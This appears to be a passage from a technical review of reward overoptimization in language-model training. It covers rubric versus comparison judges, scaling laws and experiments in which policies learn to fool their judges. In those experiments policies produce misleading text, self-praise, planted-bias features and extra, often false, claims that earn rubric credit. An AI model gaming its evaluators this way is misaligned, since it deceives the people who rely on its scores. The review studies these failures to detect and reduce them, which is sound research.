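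All eight model judges tested showed the same pattern, favoring the higher level more often when comparing answers than when scoring them with rubrics. The penalties made GPT-5.4's results worse because better answers lost more points. Without the penalties, its average scores put excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83 percent of tasks, up from 37 percent. The penalties made little difference to the lawyers' results. A weighting that works tolerably when people apply a rubric can therefore fail when a model applies it.

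The intended order is a weak stand-in for legal quality. The prompt moved all six qualities up or down together, whereas real work is often strong on some and weak on others. Higher-level answers were nearly always longer, and the lawyers' preference for excellent answers disappeared when the researchers made the weaker answers longer. The supplied rubrics were not designed to measure the six qualities. In five rubrics the team examined, 80 percent of the items matched at least one quality, but mostly completeness. Better rubrics might therefore narrow the gap. The study does not show which kind of judgement would make the better reward, because nobody trained a policy on either.

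In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found that experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them one at a time. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both ways on five aspects, such as composition. Kendall's W, which is 1 when experts produce identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. The advantage remained when the researchers equalized the number of judgements, and it tended to be larger for more subjective aspects. The experts did not use rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, so the study is better evidence about the difficulty of using a common scale than about written standards.

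### Removing disagreement or moving it

Rubrics can remove disagreement when a criterion names something specific. Two raters who would have chosen different answers about bicarbonate can both check whether an answer recommends giving about 150 milliequivalents first. In Lin's exam study, model judges given the official answer also gave almost identical marks. If raters still disagree, the developer can see which criterion they disagree about and reword it.

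One argument is that rubrics merely move disagreement to the choice of criteria and weights. In Stiennon and colleagues' wedding-dress example, four raters preferred the summary with more coverage and three preferred the more accurate one. Suppose a rubric gives coverage a weight of w and accuracy 1 − w. All seven raters could agree that the first summary meets only the coverage criterion and the second only the accuracy criterion. The summaries would then score w and 1 − w, so whoever sets w above or below 0.5 decides which one wins.

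A scalar reward model fitted to those seven votes would at least have kept the gap small, but a rubric's weights need not reflect how many people hold each view. GRPO's normalization can also hide how close a decision was. In a group containing only these two kinds of summary, it pushes the policy toward the first as strongly at w = 0.51 as at w = 0.9. If one model writes the rubrics and another applies them, repeated gradings may agree closely even though many people would reject the rubrics' priorities.

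On this evidence, rubrics remove much of the disagreement about definite facts and shift most of the disagreement about priorities to the choice of weights. This helps because people can read and dispute a weight before training begins. But an error in the rubric affects every grader that uses it, a risk that pairwise comparisons from many raters partly avoid. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that extra grading may do little to fix such an error.

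Asking more people to write criteria does not settle whose priorities should count. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) separates drawing out people's values from reconciling them into a training target. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) addresses the first task by collecting rubrics from a crowd for contested prompts. Scores based on these rubrics predicted how people outside the fitting data ranked answers, and the rubrics let researchers inspect the reasons for a preference. But a score that predicts the crowd's overall ranking can still override a minority, as a majority vote does.

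A developer can check how much this choice matters by asking several people to weight the same criteria separately, then ranking the policy's answers under each set of weights. If the ranking stays the same, their different priorities don't matter for that prompt. If it changes, a more accurate judge won't help, and someone has to decide whether the policy should follow one set of priorities or ask the user which one applies.

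## Overoptimization through the judge's errors

Even if everyone accepts a rubric's criteria and weights, the judge that applies them will make mistakes. On a fixed set of answers, a few mistakes slightly lower the judge's accuracy. They do more harm in training, because the policy learns to write more of whatever the judge wrongly credits. Eventually, quality by an independent measure can fall while the training reward keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization, and Stiennon and colleagues observed it with summaries in 2020.

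### Measuring the decline in early reward models

Having people rate answers at every stage of many training runs costs too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then trained a policy to maximize a small model's score and used the gold model to check whether the policy's answers had improved. With only one rater, there is no disagreement between raters, so any gap between the two scores comes from the small model's errors.

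The team optimized with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, without further training. They also used reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. For both methods, they measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

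With the starting policy's average score set to 0, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors then lower it. The values differ between the two methods. Each curve peaks where its slope is 0.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
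|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α / β | e^(α/β) |

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gold score then peaks at a distance of 2, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. The gain disappears at a distance of 4, which would take about 24 million. Best-of-n therefore seldom goes far past its peak in practice, but reinforcement learning can if training isn't stopped early enough. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

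Larger reward models had smaller values of β. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, so the improvement came almost entirely from the smaller β. If α is 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the peak score from 1.8 to 3.1. A moderately better reward model can support much more training, but the curve still has a peak for any β above 0.

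Gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not.

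The decline requires errors that get worse as the policy moves toward unfamiliar answers, and Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to such errors. Random errors alone would not explain it. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score would be a real improvement, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall.

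Replacing the reward model regularly, as Anthropic's team did, should help. If the policy covers the same total distance using k successive reward models with the same α and β, the formula puts the peak k times further away and k times higher. Gao and colleagues derived the formula for this case but didn't test it, and they expected it to fail when k is large. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning curve also describes the win rates of policies trained with methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model.

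Later work found how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. They attribute this to M comparisons covering at most 2M answers, since the expected best of that many normally distributed scores grows only at about this rate.

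By that formula, they would need about 1.2 billion comparisons to repeat the improvement they got by going from 600 to 300,000. A straight line in log M fit the smallest model's results almost as well, and gives 150 million. Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon stops being a practical way to postpone overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one, and a model supplied their comparisons, so the result still needs testing in ordinary training with human preferences.

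### Reasoning judges and the judge they copied

In their study of judges for open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues applied the same design to language-model judges, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold model, or reference judge. They trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The non-reasoning judges, which had up to 14 billion parameters, all led to overoptimization, with or without rubrics. Most of the policies trained with them eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, and a KL penalty did not stop the reference judge's scores from falling. The reference judge's scores kept rising when policies were trained with judges that had learned to copy its long reasoning.

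Before fine-tuning, rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9, on a scale where 100 is perfect. After the judge was fine-tuned on the reference judge's scores, rubrics added less than 2 points, apparently because it had already learned most of the reference judge's standard from examples.

The successful reasoning judges learned in two stages, first by imitating the reference judge's written reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage helped mainly by reducing the share of badly formatted verdicts from 5–10 percent to less than 1 percent.

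Judges trained by reinforcement learning without distillation led to the usual rise and fall. With 4 billion parameters, such a judge had an agreement of 85.1, compared with 85.9 for the distilled judge of the same size. The two judges differed by less than one point on fixed answers but led to opposite results in training, so the copied reasoning must have mattered in a way that agreement doesn't measure.

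The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues had the reference judge reason at low, medium and high effort, then trained a separate 8-billion-parameter judge on the reasoning from each level.

| Effort | Average thinking tokens | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 | Worst overoptimization of the three |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 | Better, especially for the Qwen2.5 policy |
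| High | 982 | 89.3 | Kept rising to high levels |

Policies trained with the low-effort judge reached high training rewards sooner than those trained with the medium-effort judge, which suggests that its errors were easier to find. A judge that writes 43 tokens can produce only a sentence or two, which is hardly enough to check a long answer against several requirements. The low-effort judge was also trained on 125,000 examples, compared with roughly 165,000 for each of the others, because the team kept only cases where the reference judge reached the same verdict as at high effort. The smaller dataset could explain part of its disadvantage, but not the difference between medium and high effort.

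However, the high scores came from text that misled the judges, and it misled more than the reference judge. On the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge beat the baseline model about 90 percent of the time. That put this small policy above Gemini 2.5, which scored 85 percent. Rewriting the reference judge's instructions didn't fix the problem.

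The same thing happened with judges that compared two answers, so scoring answers one at a time was not the cause. A non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge's choice 90.0 percent of the time, and a reasoning judge 94.8 percent. Only training with the reasoning judge produced a policy that the reference judge rated highly, and that policy also relied on misleading text.

A likely explanation is that a judge trained to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning also reproduces its errors, so a policy that exploits the trained judge also scores well with the reference judge. This could not happen in Gao and colleagues' design, which defined the gold score as the truth. They had warned that their curves might not hold once models were capable enough to manipulate a reward model. Since gpt-oss-120b can be wrong, a rising score from it could reflect either better answers or an error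 that both judges share, and Liu and colleagues had to read the answers to find out which.

### Counting wrongly credited criteria

The judges in that study gave each answer one overall score. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined judges that decide each criterion separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, applied the same rubrics to the policies' answers. Any gap between the judge's score and the panel's therefore comes from how they applied the criteria.

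The team checked 300 test prompts in each field every 25 training steps. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge marked it as met when it had marked it as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3, but only two members reject the one with weight 2, the exploitation rate is 3/10, or 30 percent. The rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it is a cautious estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

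| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score of the medical policy | 0.293 | 0.319 |
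| Final HealthBench score of the medical policy | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply in both fields while the panel's score improved much less and then leveled off. By the end, most of what the judge newly credited was wrong. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem in medicine. Their exploitation rates also began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, although the panel scored their answers higher overall.

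The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge's mistakes stay constant, because the policy may be running out of real improvements to make. HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a separate check. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, so the weak judge's errors undid only part of the benefit of training. With the strong judge, the score peaked at step 350 and then barely changed.

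Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judges had wrongly credited each of 53,447 criteria, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common. Suppose, for example, that a criterion requires an answer to recommend giving about 150 milliequivalents of bicarbonate first and to explain why.

- **Partly met criteria (36 percent).** The judge credits an answer that gives the dose without the explanation.
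- **Unstated content (35 percent).** The answer never recommends a first dose, but the judge infers one from its other advice.
- **Imprecise matches (29 percent).** The answer discusses bicarbonate treatment in general, and the judge accepts that as close enough.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Both had clear instructions to credit a criterion only if an answer met every part of it, so telling a judge to be strict isn't enough to prevent them. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might prevent some errors of the first kind, though the study did not test this.

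The strong judge's results don't isolate the effect of reasoning. gpt-oss-120b is a reasoning model, whereas GPT-4o-mini wrote only a short explanation before each verdict, but the two also differ in age, training and cost. Among the other candidates, size was a poor guide to strength. gpt-oss-20b agreed with the panel about 91 percent of the time, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed only 62 percent of the time in medicine and 68 percent in science because it gave far too much credit.

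The panel may also overstate the strong judge's remaining errors. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science on a measure of agreement that weights passes and fails equally. The panel members did hardly better, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. Some of the credits that the panel rejected could therefore be correct. However, Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b only after 700 to 1,000 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues' runs ended before step 500. Steps in the two studies involve different amounts of data, but the strong judge's exploitation rate might not stay steady in longer training. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

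### A warning sign in the policy itself

Calling three expensive models to check every criterion isn't practical for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric and without it:

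gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4 / 0.5), or −0.22. A gap near 0 means the policy already tends to answer as if it could see the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's best score. With the weak judge, the gap leveled off or worsened midway through training, while the training reward gave no sign that training should stop. The gap works as a measure because the policy can write much better answers when it sees the rubric. In medicine, the panel gave such answers 0.75 even before training, higher than any policy scored without seeing the rubric.

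A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training without consulting a second judge. But it can't detect faults in the rubric itself. Those faults seem to have led even policies trained with the strong judge to write longer answers that judges without the rubric rated worse overall.

### Planting a known error in the judge

A real judge has many overlapping biases, so researchers can't easily tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored answers against rubrics, and a second checked for one irrelevant feature, which added 0.5 to the reward if present. The features were particular words, a tone of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a specific format. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either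 instruction-following or medical prompts.

In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the bonus. Its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stagnated or fell. The team dated the start of exploitation to the step when the gap between the two scores had widened and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. They also checked whether good answers tended to have the feature in the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. The odds ratio in the table is the odds that a good answer had the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one did.

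| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias raised the instruction benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4.

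Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature that the judge favored already tended to appear in good answers. Training for quality makes such a feature more common, so the policy gets the bonus more often. Errors that look harmless are therefore the most urgent to look for. The pattern is only suggestive because there were six runs, but it held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

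Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks and did the most damage, leaving the policy worse than before training. Perhaps this is because it was more common in poor answers to begin with. A short test run would have missed it. The format bias spread unusually slowly once the policy had found it. The policy could produce the required format only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. A more capable policy would probably exploit such a bias faster.

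Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to find the start of exploitation from training logs, without access to the separate scores. It compared answers from different stages of training and detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the start were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six. Self-praise, for example, may be hard to recognize as a problem without seeing that it has spread to nearly every answer.

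A planted bonus is easier to exploit than most real errors because it is large and never changes. These experiments show how a policy finds an error, but not how often ordinary judges have errors this easy to exploit.

### Scoring with part of the rubric

If a policy can exploit an error because the judge repeats it at every step, varying the criteria might help. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly removes a share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with each other. The method needs no extra judge calls.

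Dropout doesn't change which answers score higher on average, but it adds noise, mostly to the scores of answers that depend on a single criterion. Suppose two answers are each 1 point above their group's average before GRPO's normalization. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If each criterion has an independent 50 percent chance of removal, both leads shrink to 0.5 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first answer and only 0.16 for the second. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

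In one study, Qwen3 models were trained on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored the policies on two benchmarks outside the training data, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72 percent. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes favored the policy. It rejected at most 3.1 percent of the criteria that Claude accepted.

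The table shows Claude's scores in percent. The columns for 0, 30 and 50 percent dropout give averages over steps 400 to 600, and the last column gives the best score at any step without dropout.

| Policy size and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
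| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. The largest science policy still lost 16 points from its peak with 50 percent dropout, compared with almost 22 points without it. Removing 60 percent of the criteria made the medical policy slightly worse than no dropout, perhaps because too few remained to cover the qualities of a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a group's answers also did worse than no dropout.

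In every row, stopping at the best step without dropout would have given a higher score than late training with dropout. Picking the best of many checks raises the score partly by luck, but that can't account for gaps of 10 points or more in science. A developer who can run a good reference judge every 20 steps should probably use it to decide when to stop. Dropout is more useful when nobody can tell where the peak is, or when training must continue for other reasons.

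Many rubrics include the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. If two criteria cover the same requirement, dropping each independently with 50 percent probability removes both only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which improved Claude's scores further at every model size. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable.

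### What reasoning, rubrics and judge strength each change

A stronger judge leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, so real improvement lasts longer. Larger reward models had the same effect in 2022. No experiment has found a judge strong enough to have no exploitable errors, and stronger judges seem to make the same kinds of mistakes less often than weaker ones do. Developers should therefore expect to reach the old limit later in training.

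Rubrics make it easier to see and correct what a judge wrongly credits, but they have not prevented overoptimization, whether the judge gave one overall score or graded each criterion separately.

The effect of reasoning is harder to assess. Long reasoning copied from a strong judge kept that judge's scores rising, but it did not ensure that the answers were good. It may have made overoptimization harder to detect, because the usual sign is a falling score from the reference judge. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of judge strength, researchers would need to train policies on separate criteria, using the same judge with and without reasoning, and then have people assess the answers.

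Until then, the choice of reference matters as much as the choice of training judge. A judge that was used to train the training judge is a poor check on it. A model from another developer is better, although GPT-4.1's response to Liu and colleagues' policy shows that different models can share a weakness. Programs can check whatever is exactly verifiable. For the rest, someone should regularly read the highest-scoring answers.

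## Overoptimization through what the rubric leaves out

A rubric gap is an aspect of quality that the rubric omits or gives too little weight. Because of such gaps, a judge can apply every criterion correctly and still score the worse answer higher.

Suppose the bicarbonate rubric, whose seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3, uses the positive wording for the pitfall. One answer meets all seven criteria but also falsely claims that bicarbonate lowers blood sodium, raises potassium, and can safely share an infusion line with calcium. No criterion covers these claims, so the answer scores 5.3 / 5.3, or 1.0. A second answer contains no errors but misses the optional criterion, the meaning of one laboratory value, and scores 5.0 / 5.3, or 0.94. If a GRPO group contains equal numbers of both answers, the first has an advantage of +1 and the second −1, so training makes the answer with the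 false claims more likely.

A policy can drift toward answers with more errors even if it never finds a false statement that scores well. It has no access to the rubric during training, so it can raise its score by adding statements that might meet a criterion. Suppose each extra statement has a 20 percent chance of meeting a criterion worth 0.05 and a 10 percent chance of being false. Each one then adds 0.01 to the expected score, and false statements don't lower it. As long as unmet criteria remain, 30 extra statements would add about 0.3 to the score and about three errors to the answer.

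### Judging the same answers without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem by having the same three models judge answers with and without the rubrics. They compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, to the model it started from. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without them, it preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent. Both methods produced a majority for one answer on 432 of the 500 prompts, and the majorities matched on only 27.8 percent of those prompts.

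For the rubric-free judgements, each model rated the two answers in both orders, scoring each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The table shows the average ratings for the starting model's answers and how they changed after training. The last column gives the changes on HealthBench prompts, which the policy had not trained on.

| Quality | Starting model, medical prompts | Change, medical prompts | Change, HealthBench |
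|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Errors by the training judge can't explain the reversal on their own, because the panel applied the rubrics itself and still preferred the trained policy. But they did make the decline larger. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. (The 0.95 figure differs slightly from the table, probably because a single model supplied the ratings for this comparison.) In science, the rating fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in science, the policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6 percent of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

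However, the instructions for the rubric-free judges partly determined the result. The judges had to count false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. For factual correctness, one or two errors earn a 5, three or four a 3, and five or more a 1, so an answer twice as long with the same share of false claims can score lower. These instructions are sensible for medicine, but they favor shorter answers. The references were also models rather than doctors, the policy had only 7 billion parameters, and the team trained each configuration once.

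### Criteria that reward content

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward policies mainly for what their answers include. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical prompts into types. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while absence criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as an error or an invented rule. The table shows how much of the total weight each type carried and how much of that weight the answers earned before and after training.

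| Type of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Earned before (%) | Earned after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists particular items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
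| Obeys a constraint | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

Safety disclaimers improved most, although the rubric-free judges rated the trained policy's answers slightly less safe. A policy can add advice to see a doctor to almost any answer without making the rest of it safer. Answers also met the criteria against errors slightly more often after training, while the ratings for factual correctness fell. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion registers only the first error. Most answers already failed these criteria before training, so further errors didn't lower their rubric scores.

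The team also counted the factual claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They compared each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, because hard prompts tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which can hide any tendency for errors to rise with the score. Scores on presence criteria rose with the number of claims (a correlation of 0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Answers that met more of these criteria tended to contain more errors because they made more claims.

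This evidence is correlational, since nobody trained a second policy on rubrics with a different mix of criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the reversal was weaker on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5 percent of the weight. But that weighting can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less there, because the policy never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them. The prompts must differ in some other way.

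Presence criteria are easier to write than criteria that penalize errors, because an expert can list the facts that a good answer needs but not every false statement that a policy might add. Common advice on writing rubrics makes the imbalance worse by discouraging general criteria, which may be the only kind that cover an error nobody foresaw. In *Chasing the Tail*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instructed the model that wrote their rubrics to avoid vague criteria such as "the response must be accurate".

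### A new limit or an old one

Early raters compared whole answers, so anything they noticed could affect their choice. A scalar reward model trained on those choices could learn to penalize rambling without a written rule against it. A rubric gives no weight to a quality that nobody has named, including the hard-to-state intuitions for which Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most. Two other results also suggest that rubrics miss something. The Skywork reward model beat checklists on general requests, and lawyers ranked legal drafts more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them with rubrics. On this view, rubrics introduced a limit that the earlier method did not have.

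On the other view, early human-feedback training already had this limit, because a reward model could learn only what raters noticed. Bai and colleagues' workers did little fact-checking, so false statements could go unpenalized.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, put the problem in a form that covers both cases. They suppose that true quality is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, some stated and some not. If g_true is the average training update that true quality would produce, and g_rubric is the update from the stated criteria alone, then

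‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ G × Σ |w_unstated|.

G measures how strongly the policy's probabilities respond to changes in its parameters, and the sum covers the weights of all unstated criteria. The inequality gives the largest possible error, but the actual error may be much smaller, because an unstated criterion adds no error if every answer to a prompt meets it equally well. The argument doesn't depend on people having written the stated criteria down, so it would apply equally to a reward model that had learned some qualities from comparisons and missed others.

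A reward model that learns from whole answers can also pick up features that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues added 5,000 answers from other sources, such as stronger models, to 5,000 from the policy itself, and found that the added answers did not help a Bradley–Terry reward model guide the policy. They argue that such a model may learn superficial features of the stronger answers, which a rubric ignores because it doesn't list them. Other teams have trained good reward models on answers that didn't come from the policy, but they used up to 20 million examples.

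The second view seems closer to the truth, because both kinds of reward omit things and policies neglect whatever is missing. Early reward models tended to miss what hurried raters overlooked, while the gaps in rubrics tend to be things that are hard to list in advance, especially errors and irrelevant material. A developer can see a rubric's omissions before training starts, which makes them easier to repair.

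### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, pairs eight answers to each prompt from the current policy with eight from either the starting policy or the policy one step earlier. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with positive weights. After removing duplicates, it adds about eight criteria per prompt.

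One of their examples is a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this and get full marks, but one adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid. Comparing the two answers can expose that difference and lead to a criterion that penalizes irrelevant detail.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 science and mathematics prompts, all with human-written rubrics. In the table, the first two benchmarks test the general policies, and GPQA-Diamond tests the science policies.

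| Reward | AlpacaEval (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With fixed general requirements added | 44.4 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With criteria from comparisons with the starting policy | 54.0 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

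Criteria drawn from comparing answers helped more than fixed requirements or criteria drawn from single answers. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is only about four questions out of 198. On AlpacaEval, correcting for answer length shrinks the largest gain over human-written rubrics from 8.6 points to 2.4.

The length correction also helps explain an apparent conflict with Mahmoud and colleagues. AlpacaEval's judge doesn't see the training rubrics either, yet this starting model's win rate rose from 30.0 to 46.4 percent after training on human-written rubrics. With the length correction, it went from 28.2 to 28.0 percent. Whether judges without the rubrics prefer the trained policy therefore depends partly on how they treat long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues instructed their judges to mark down long answers for errors and padding.

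OnlineRubrics produced some criteria against padding, including one that rewards an answer for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration", but it is less suited to catching false statements. If two answers share an error, they don't differ on that point. If only one contains it, o3-mini still has to recognize that the statement is false, and its instructions forbid it from using its own knowledge to add criteria that don't come from one of the answers. Rezaei and colleagues did not separately measure the factual correctness of the policies' open-ended answers.

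### Telling the best answers apart

Zhang and colleagues instead improve the rubric before training, using very good answers. They argue that mistakes about the best answers do the most harm, because training with a KL penalty weights each answer by e^(r/β). Suppose the starting policy's answers are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1 and the rewards have the same spread. If q(u) is the true quality of answers with reward u, the trained policy's average quality is

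∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

At β = 0.1, a perfect reward raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. If the reward ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, the average still reaches 0.90, but if it ranks the better half in reverse, the average reaches only 0.60. A rubric can fail to rank the best answers correctly because two strong answers often meet all its criteria and tie.

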